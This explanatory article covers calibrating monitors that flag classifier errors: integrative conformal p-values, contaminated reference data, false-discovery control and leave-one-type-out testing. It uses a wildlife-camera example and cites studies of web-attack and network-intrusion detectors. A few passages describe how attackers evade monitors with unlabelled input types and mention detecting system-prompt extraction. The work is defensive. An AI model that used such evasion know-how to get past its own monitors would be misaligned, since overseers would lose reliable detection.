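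### How integrative p-values use labelled outliers

The simplest way to use labelled outliers is to train a classifier to separate them from normal examples and use its output as the score. The user then ranks each new score among the scores of held-out normal examples, as before. The false alarm guarantee still holds, because the outliers affect only the score. But the classifier can be worse than a model trained on normal examples alone, particularly when outliers are rare.

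Liang, Sesia and Sun (2024), in *Integrative conformal p-values for out-of-distribution testing with labelled outliers*, combine the two kinds of information in another way:

1. They split the normal examples into a training half and a calibration half, and do the same with the outliers.
2. They train one model on the normal examples and another on the outliers. Each model scores how unlike its own group an input is.
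3. They rank a new input among the calibration normals, which gives a p-value u₀, and among the calibration outliers, which gives a p-value u₁. A low value means that the input does not resemble that group.
4. They calculate the ratio r = u₀/u₁. It is small when the input looks unlike the normal examples and like the outliers.
5. They calculate the same ratio for every calibration normal. The final p-value is 1 plus the number of these ratios at or below the new one, divided by n + 1.

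For example, the calibration halves might contain 99 correct predictions and 19 labelled errors. A new photograph has u₀ = 0.08, so an ordinary conformal test with a 5% limit would accept it. But it closely resembles the known errors, with u₁ = 0.8, so its ratio u₀/u₁ is 0.1. If only two of the 99 correct predictions have a ratio of 0.1 or less, the final p-value is 3/100, which is below the 5% limit, and the monitor rejects the photograph.

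Step 5 is needed because the ratio is not a useful p-value by itself. Since u₁ is never above 1, the ratio u₀/u₁ is never below u₀, so a monitor that rejected ratios below 0.05 would reject too rarely. Ranking the ratios brings the false alarm rate back up to the permitted 5%.

The guarantee holds because the method treats the new input and the 99 calibration normals identically, and neither model trains on any of them. If the new input is normal, swapping it with one of the 99 only swaps their ratios, so its ratio is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. This proof requires no assumptions about the outliers, so the false alarm limit holds even if they are old, unrepresentative or mislabelled, although the monitor may catch fewer errors.

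The same reasoning allows an automatic choice between models. Liang and colleagues pick the model whose median score differs most between the calibration outliers and a group containing the normal calibration examples and the new input. The choice does not depend on which member of that group is the new input, so the ranking argument still holds. The method can also reverse a score if the outliers look less extreme than the normal examples. In their simulations, running up to 100 models and instead keeping the one that flagged the most inputs raised the false alarm rate well above its limit.

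When labels are scarce, splitting the data leaves few examples for each step. The ecologist's 60 errors would leave 30 for training and 30 for calibration. A cross-validated version of the method uses the data more efficiently and caught more outliers in the simulations. But it includes each new input in the training data for most of its models, so the ecologist would have to train several models for every photograph.

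### How much the outliers help

Liang and colleagues measured power, or recall, which is the share of outliers that a test catches. They compared their method with two hypothetical analysts, each of whom already knew which of six models would do best. One analyst's models were trained on normal examples, and the other's were classifiers trained on both normal examples and outliers. The paper plots the results but doesn't give percentages in the text.

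In the first simulation, with 1,000 measurements per example, the outliers usually looked less extreme than the normal examples, so the best model trained on normal examples caught almost none of them. The two-group classifiers also failed unless there was plenty of data and the groups were similar in size. Integrative p-values had the highest power, but most of the gain came from model selection, since a simpler method that used the outliers only to choose and orient the model did nearly as well. The ratio gave a slight further improvement when outliers made up a large share of the data.

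The main test on real data used photographs of ten animal species, with hamsters and guinea pigs as normal examples and the other eight species as outliers. It used either 1,000 or 7,824 labelled normal photographs and between 10 and 1,000 labelled outliers. Models trained on normal examples worked better when there were few labelled outliers, and two-group classifiers worked better when the groups were closer in size. Integrative p-values did well throughout, and in some settings they beat both hypothetical analysts.

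The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. In telling cars from other objects, integrative p-values detected nearly every outlier, but so did the best model trained on normal examples. On medical datasets for thyroid disease and calcifications, the best two-group classifier had more power than the integrative method. A user would not know in advance which classifier would be best, so the method's automatic choice may still be useful.

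Liang and colleagues also derive a rough condition for the ratio to help in large samples. The average u₁ of normal examples should be below 1/ln(n₁ + 1), where n₁ is the number of calibration outliers. With 30 calibration errors, this limit is 0.29. If the outlier model could not distinguish correct predictions from errors, the average u₁ of correct predictions would be about 0.5 and the condition would fail. The ecologist can check this condition before using the method.

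Meeting the condition does not ensure a gain. Suppose both models use the same single score, as on the two bell curves. The average u₁ of correct predictions is only 0.08. But u₀ falls and u₁ rises as the score increases, so the ratio ranks the photographs in the same order as the score did, and the final p-values are the same as without the errors. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since under a fixed limit on false alarms, labelled errors can help only by improving the ranking.

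No published study seems to have tested integrative p-values with correct predictions as the normal group and misclassifications as the outliers. The animal experiment did not test this, because a hamster mistaken for a guinea pig would count as normal there, even though a monitor should catch that mistake. The gain could be smaller for misclassifications, since a misclassified wallaby probably looks more like other wallabies than a jaguar looks like a hamster. It could also disappear if the errors after deployment no longer resemble the labelled ones.

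### Unlabelled errors in the reference set

Checking all 1,000 reference photographs takes time, so the ecologist might use them without checking them and hope that the few errors among them do little harm. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that under realistic conditions such contamination makes the test more cautious than intended. Errors usually have high scores, so including them puts more reference scores above a new correct prediction and raises its p-value. The false alarm rate stays below the limit, but the monitor misses more errors.

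Even a good score does not solve this problem. Suppose 10% of the reference photographs are errors and all of them score higher than every correct prediction. A threshold that rejects the top 5% would raise no false alarms, but it would miss half of the errors.

Contamination could slightly raise the false alarm rate if the hidden errors scored lower than the correct predictions. With a large reference set, the rate cannot exceed α/(1 − c), where α is the false alarm limit and c is the share of errors in the set. For a 5% limit and 5% contamination, the maximum rate is 5.3%.

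Deleting the most suspicious photographs without checking them is riskier, because some of them are correct predictions with unusually high scores. Bashari and colleagues label a small number of the most suspicious reference cases, such as 50, and remove only those that turn out to be outliers. On real datasets, this method, called Label-Trim, caught more outliers than using the contaminated reference set as it was, and it kept false alarms within the limit.

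The two bell curves show why a few labels can be enough. The table is for a hypothetical set of 1,000 reference photographs, 50 of which the classifier gets wrong, with a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Reference set | Labels needed | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions only | 1,000 | 1.65 | 5.0% | 36% |
| All photographs | 0 | 1.95 | 2.5% | 48% |
| Without the 50 highest scores | 0 | 1.50 | 6.6% | 31% |
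| Without the errors among the 50 highest scores | 50 | 1.69 | 4.6% | 38% |

About 26 of the 50 highest-scoring photographs are errors. Removing these errors lowers the miss rate from 48% to 38%, close to the 36% the ecologist would get by labelling everything. The other 24 errors, which are outside the top 50, remain in the reference set but score too low to affect the threshold much.

These 26 errors score too high to give a fair estimate of the miss rate, but the integrative method could still use them as labelled outliers because its guarantee does not require a representative sample.

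### Testing many predictions at once

A 5% limit can still allow a lot of needless work. On the 119,000 photographs from Tasmania, a classifier with 94% accuracy would make about 112,000 correct predictions, and the monitor would reject about 5,600 of them. The ecologist may care more about the share of reviews that are needless. Statisticians call this share the false discovery proportion, and its average the false discovery rate. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the false discovery proportion is one minus precision.

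The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate. It sorts the p-values of all m predictions in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and rejects the k predictions with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 photographs and a 10% limit on needless reviews, rejecting one photograph requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, while rejecting ten requires ten p-values of at most 0.001. Whether the monitor rejects a photograph therefore depends on the others in the batch.

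The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all come from the same reference set. If the normal scores in that set happen to be low, every new photograph looks more suspect. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can invalidate Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many new inputs as reference examples, the test gives 20.5% false alarms instead of the intended 5%. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below its limit on average. The proof does not extend to integrative p-values, whose dependence is more complicated. Liang and colleagues provide a corrected procedure for those, although the ordinary one also stayed within the limit in their experiments.

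A procedure that never rejects anything also satisfies the limit. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, examined when conformal tests have enough power to be useful. With n reference examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so k rejections are possible only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m.

With 1,000 reference examples, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% limit, the procedure has to reject at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains five anomalies, even a score that separates them perfectly has a power of only 3.1%. The procedure can reject them only if at least five normal inputs also score above the whole reference set. The batch has about as many normal inputs as the reference set, so the chance of this is roughly (1/2)⁵. With ten anomalies, the same score would detect all of them.

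A larger batch makes the condition harder to meet unless the number of errors grows with it. With 940 reference examples and a 10% limit, the ecologist needs at least 11 rejections in a batch of 1,000 and 1,265 in a batch of 119,000. Splitting the photographs into smaller batches doesn't help if the share of errors is the same in each.

Real scores make the problem worse. On the two bell curves with 5% errors, an unlimited reference set and a very large batch, limiting needless reviews to 10% of all reviews would put the threshold at 3.24, where the monitor catches only 11% of the errors. Reaching that threshold requires p-values of about 0.0006, which are impossible with fewer than about 1,700 reference examples. With 940 examples, the procedure would reject nothing for about four in five reference sets. The ordinary 5% limit on false alarms catches 64% of the errors, but about 60% of its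 reviews are needless.

A larger reference set would remove the restriction on small p-values, but only a better score could raise the 11% much. If the errors' scores had a mean of 3 instead of 2, the monitor would catch 62% of the errors at the same 10% limit. AUROC would rise only from 0.92 to 0.98, because it averages over all false alarm rates, whereas this test depends on very low ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that scores with the same AUROC could differ in power by tens of percentage points. Power also varied greatly between reference sets of the same size. In tests on eight datasets with three detectors, power was sometimes low even when the reference set was large enough to make the anomalies detectable in principle.

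A large batch contains some information about errors even without labels. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) describes AdaDetect, which trains a classifier to separate known normal examples from a mixture of calibration and new examples. If the new photographs contain distinctive errors, the classifier can learn to recognise them. But it might equally learn to recognise a change in the weather, which would make it less useful for finding misnamed animals.

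The ecologist can check the condition on k without labelled errors, because it depends only on the size of the reference set, the size of the batch and the chosen limit. This check does not show how many errors the monitor will catch. To estimate that, the ecologist has to run the whole procedure on batches containing labelled errors, preferably with several reference sets.

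## When new errors differ from the labelled ones

Two-sided calibration relies on future errors resembling the labelled ones. The ecologist's 60 errors might mostly involve half-hidden wallabies, while next year's might involve a species that has just reached the island. The problem is worse when an attacker is trying to get past the monitor, because they can look for a kind of input that nobody has labelled.

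### What can change, and which thresholds it breaks

A threshold's performance depends on the error rate, the scores of errors and the scores of correct predictions. The table shows whether a threshold still reliably meets its aim when only one of these changes.

| Aim of the threshold | Error rate changes | Scores of errors change | Scores of correct predictions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit false alarms | Yes | Yes | No |
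| Limit misses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximise g-mean | Yes | No | No |
| Minimise cost, maximise F1, or limit errors among accepted predictions | No | No | No |

Normal-only calibration keeps its false alarm rate when the error rate or the errors' scores change, but not when the scores of correct predictions change. In the bell-curve example, if dirt on a lens raised those scores by half a standard deviation, the customary threshold of 1.645 would reject 12.6% of correct predictions instead of 5%. The threshold of 0.72 would still limit misses to 10%, but its false alarm rate would rise from 24% to 41%.

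Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found a mild case of this in network traffic. Thresholds set for 1% false alarms on earlier traffic gave 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, found a more serious case. They replaced the attack in each of 62 web requests with a harmless value. Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability of an attack, flagged 37% of the harmless versions at a threshold that flagged about 5% of ordinary browsing.

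The ecologist would notice extra false alarms, because they appear among the photographs to review. A change in the errors' scores is harder to spot without random audits.

### Relative scoring bias

Labelled errors can do more damage when they train the score as well as setting the threshold. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this damage by comparing two detectors at the same false alarm rate. Their relative scoring bias is a difference in recall:

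relative scoring bias = recall of the second detector − recall of the first.

If the first detector learned from normal data alone and the second also learned from labelled anomalies, a positive value means the labels helped. The value can be positive for one type of anomaly and negative for another.

They compared six detectors, two of which learn only from normal data. Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal examples near a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the score. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each example and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The other four also learn from labelled anomalies. Deep SAD and the Hypersphere Classifier extend Deep SVDD, and a supervised autoencoder and the Autoencoding Binary Classifier extend the autoencoder.

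The three datasets were Fashion-MNIST, with ten classes of clothing; StatLog, with satellite images of six kinds of ground; and measurements of mobile-phone radio signals, with normal use and four kinds of misuse. In the main tests, one class was normal and another supplied the labelled anomalies. Ye and colleagues measured recall separately for each type of anomaly. They always set the threshold from normal data to give a 5% false alarm rate, so the labelled anomalies could affect only the score.

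The table gives recall on the radio signals. Two kinds of misuse occupy a narrow band of frequencies, and two occupy a wide band, with or without an obstacle in the signal's path.

| Type of misuse | Deep SVDD, normal data only | Deep SAD, also trained on 10 ms narrowband | Deep SAD, also trained on unobstructed wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
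| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training on one narrowband signal gave a relative scoring bias of more than +90 points for both narrowband types, but −61 and −49 points for the wideband ones. Somebody who tested the new detector only on narrowband misuse would have seen a large improvement and missed the losses.

The retrained detector still had higher average recall across the four types, at 70% compared with 51% for Deep SVDD. An attacker who knew which signal each detector missed most often would get past Deep SVDD 98% of the time with the 5 ms signal, and past the retrained detector 62% of the time with obstructed wideband. The retrained detector is worse only if most of the misuse it has to catch is wideband.

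A wider choice of labelled anomalies reduces the losses but doesn't remove them. In a Fashion-MNIST test with tops as the normal class, adding shirts to the training data lowered recall on boots from 92% to 29%. With an equal mix of shirts and sneakers, recall on boots was 95%, but recall on trousers fell from 32% to 5%.

### Why anomalies close to normal did more harm

Ye and colleagues found little harm when the labelled anomalies looked very different from normal data, as the wideband signals did. They suggest that anomalies resembling normal data probably force larger changes to the score.

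The supervised autoencoder shows how this could happen. Each labelled anomaly adds 1/e to the training loss, where e is its reconstruction error, so its influence on the network's updates is proportional to 1/e². An anomaly that looks almost normal, with an error of 0.5, therefore has 400 times the influence of one that the network already reconstructs badly, with an error of 10. Training then has to reshape the score around the small differences between the near-normal anomaly and normal data, and other differences may stop affecting the score.

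*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* illustrates this failure with blood pressure. If every known patient has high blood pressure, a classifier that separates patients from healthy people will classify very low pressure as healthy. Suppose healthy readings follow N(0,1) and known patients' readings follow N(2,1). A reading of −4 is extremely unlikely for a healthy person but even less likely for a known patient, so the patient-to-healthy likelihood ratio is only e^(−10). A score based on distance from the healthy average would easily flag the reading as abnormal.

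The radio test is weak evidence that training on distant anomalies is harmless, because recall on the narrowband signals was already 2–3% and could hardly fall. But when the labelled anomalies were sneakers, the Hypersphere Classifier's recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11%. StatLog provides better support for the claim. Training Deep SAD on red soil, which looks unlike the normal class there, raised recall on all four other kinds of ground, including one that Deep SVDD already caught 96% of the time.

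A detector trained on obvious anomalies may also learn little about subtle ones. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on obvious anomalies and gradually replaced the test anomalies with subtle, unknown types. Detectors designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies performed best when all the types were known, but did worse than general-purpose classifiers when a moderate share were unknown. Methods that model normal data were more stable, though usually no better than unsupervised baselines.

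One remedy is to add artificial anomalies to the training data. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* adds as many random points as there are real training examples, spread evenly over the range of the data. In the blood-pressure example, if half of the anomalies were spread evenly from −6 to 6, the likelihood ratio at −4 would rise from almost zero to about 300. This method improved a plain classifier on 19 of 24 unknown categories. For unseen denial-of-service attacks, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.35 to 0.79. But random points train a detector to flag unusual inputs, so they won't help the ecologist with errors on familiar-looking photographs.

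*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) also found that the variety of training anomalies matters. In a test on coloured handwritten digits, red digits and the digit one in any colour counted as normal. A classifier trained to separate these from blue anomalies had an AUROC of 75%. The same kind of classifier reached 98% when it was trained with coloured letters as stand-in anomalies instead. A version of Deep SVDD trained on normal data alone averaged about 77% over seven choices of normal class, so the blue anomalies may have added little or nothing.

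### Leaving out one type at a time

Ordinary cross-validation does not reveal these problems, because every type of error appears in both the training and the test data. In leave-one-type-out testing, the tester sets aside all errors of one type, trains the score and chooses the threshold without them, then measures recall on them. The tester repeats this for each type.

Suppose the ecologist's classifier makes three equally common types of error. Their scores follow N(3,1) for blurred photographs, N(2,1) for half-hidden animals, and N(1,1) for look-alike species. Scores for correct predictions follow N(0,1). The score is fixed, and the ecologist chooses the threshold that misses 10% of the errors of the two known types.

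| Type left out | Threshold | False alarm rate | Misses of the left-out type | Misses of that type at 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.06 | 48% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Half hidden | 0.15 | 44% | 3% | 36% |
| Look-alike species | 1.06 | 14% | 52% | 74% |

The 10% limit holds for the first two types but fails badly for look-alike species. The two-sided threshold still misses fewer of them than the customary one, but raises nearly three times as many false alarms. The miss rate for the next new type could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

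Kisielewicz and colleagues ran this kind of test on seven families of web attack. In one family, path traversal, the attacker tries to reach files outside the folders a website is meant to serve. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a detector based on the language model ModernBERT caught 99.8% of these attacks when it had trained on others of the same kind, and 55.4% when it had not. For a simpler detector based on short strings of characters, the share caught fell from 97.3% to 2.1%.

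Zaro found similar gaps for four detectors of network attacks. With false alarms at 1%, all four caught at least 99.9% of attacks of known types. Their average recall on left-out types was 76% for a random forest, 40% for XGBoost (another method based on decision trees), and 26% and 23% for two neural networks.

Detectors sometimes work well on new types. All four of Zaro's detectors caught every unseen attack that flooded a target from many machines at once, probably because the training data included a similar attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average recall of 99.98%, with no false alarms, on left-out families of prompts that try to extract a language model's hidden instructions. Probes for language-model errors also handle some new types better than others.

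Testing a monitor on slightly altered copies of known errors is a poor substitute for testing it on a left-out type. Zaro modified known attacks to evade the detectors, and with modest changes the lowest recall was 91%. The neural network with that recall caught only 26% of left-out types.

AUROC can be just as misleading. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans, which probe a computer for open connections, but caught only 10% of them at the working threshold. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.755 on two left-out families caught none of their 159 examples.

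The test can be too easy if the types share a quirk of data collection. Kisielewicz and colleagues' simpler detector caught 88% of cross-site scripting attacks when that family was left out, but only 15% after they decoded special characters that were written the same way in several attack families. The ecologist might have a similar problem if all the labelled errors came from one camera. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) also leaves out normal sessions from the machines that produced the left-out attacks. For the ecologist, that would mean leaving out correct predictions from the cameras that produced the left-out errors.

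A single training run is not enough either. ModernBERT's recall on left-out traversal ranged from 50% to 81% over ten runs on the same data. One of Zaro's neural networks caught 88% of an unseen type in one run and none of it in the other four, although that test set was small.

The number of error families also limits what the test can establish, however many errors each family contains. If a monitor did well on all seven left-out families, the 95% upper bound on the share of new families that would defeat it would still be 35%. This bound assumes that new families are like a random draw from the same source as the old ones, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make that assumption false.

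### Keeping labelled errors out of the score

Ye and colleagues used labelled anomalies to build the score and normal data to set the threshold. The ecologist could instead keep a score built without labelled errors and use labelled errors only to set the threshold.

This leaves the ranking unchanged. If the labelled errors lead the ecologist to lower the threshold, the monitor still catches every error it caught before, of any type, and probably some more. It also raises more false alarms, which the ecologist can measure.

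Labelled errors can make the monitor miss more new errors if they raise the threshold. Suppose the labelled errors are easy to detect, with scores following N(4,1), the error rate is 5%, and a miss counts as much as ten false alarms. The best threshold for these errors is 2.16. If the new errors follow N(1,1), that threshold misses 88% of them, compared with 74% at the usual 1.645. Dang and colleagues saw a similar effect when unrelated threats in the validation set raised the threshold. The ecologist can prevent this by never setting the threshold above the 95% point of the correct predictions, but that also gives up any reduction in false alarms from a higher threshold.

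A forecast of the miss rate can still be wrong. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a two-sided conformal rule that was meant to let through at most 5% of attacks. It accepts a request only if its score is below those of about 95% of known attacks and outside the top 1% of harmless scores. With ModernBERT, the rule let through 65% of the traversal attacks that had been left out. The known attacks scored so high that the 1% condition decided every case, so a threshold set from harmless requests alone would have accepted the same requests. Including the known attacks only made the rule look much safer than it was. Kisielewicz and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from a limit on false alarms instead.

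A score that ignores labelled errors can also be much worse at finding new ones. Zaro's two detectors trained only on normal traffic caught an average of 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks, far below the four detectors trained on other attack types. The first two had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, but few attacks looked more unusual than the most unusual 1% of harmless traffic, because harmless traffic contains so many oddities. In *VX-One* (2026), four detectors trained on attacks had median AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on unseen families in one dataset, while a distance score fitted to a single class reached 0.65 to 0.87.

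These results are hard to reconcile with the view in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) that a detector trained on one class of anomaly can recognise an unseen class only as a departure from normality. New attacks often share features with old ones. A classifier's new errors may also resemble its old ones, but this probably depends on the classifier, so leave-one-type-out testing should compare both kinds of score.

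### Running two monitors together

The ecologist could also run a normal-only monitor beside one trained on errors, and review any photograph that either rejects. The normal-only monitor should catch some of the new errors that the other misses. However, the two monitors' false alarms add up unless they fall on the same photographs.

Suppose correct predictions follow N(0,1) on both scores, and errors of every type follow N(2,1) on the normal-only score. On the error-trained score, known errors follow N(3,1), but new errors follow N(0,1), the same as correct predictions. For the table, we also assume that the two scores are otherwise independent.

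| Monitor | False alarm rate | Known errors caught | New errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-only | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Error-trained | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| Both, each limited to 5% | 9.75% | 97% | 66% |
| Normal-only, looser threshold | 9.75% | 76% | 76% |
| Both, together limited to 5% | 5% | 93% | 53% |

When each monitor is allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, the pair appears to beat either monitor alone on both kinds of error, but only because it raises almost twice as many false alarms. At that higher rate, the normal-only monitor alone would catch more of the new errors. When the pair's combined false-alarm rate is limited to 5%, its detection rate is 11 points lower than the normal-only monitor's on new errors and 29 points higher on known ones. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who expects both kinds.

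Kisielewicz and colleagues made the comparison fair by choosing each pair of thresholds so that the two models together used up a single false alarm limit. Across three pairs of models and seven left-out families, no pair caught significantly more attacks than its better model alone. That is a demanding standard, since nobody knows in advance which model will be better on the next attack. Adding a novelty score to ModernBERT worked slightly better. The score measures how far a request's activations lie from those of the harmless requests and known attacks in the training data. It raised recall on left-out traversal from 81% to 87% in one training run, and changed recall on the other families by at most 4 points.

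Other ways of combining the two kinds of information have had mixed results or little direct testing. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* tested nine systems in which a detector trained only on normal data first picked out unfamiliar inputs and a classifier then judged the rest. None did better than chance. *IMPACT* (2026), a detector for time series, instead adds a measure of deviation from normal data to a score trained on anomalies. The sum needs only one threshold, so the false alarm rate is easier to control.

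If the ecologist runs two monitors, the limit should apply to the share of correct predictions that at least one of them rejects. If both monitors tend to reject the same odd photographs, that share may be barely more than 5%, which leaves little to correct. With Dario and colleagues' runway detector, however, adding two monitors to the first raised false alarms almost fivefold.
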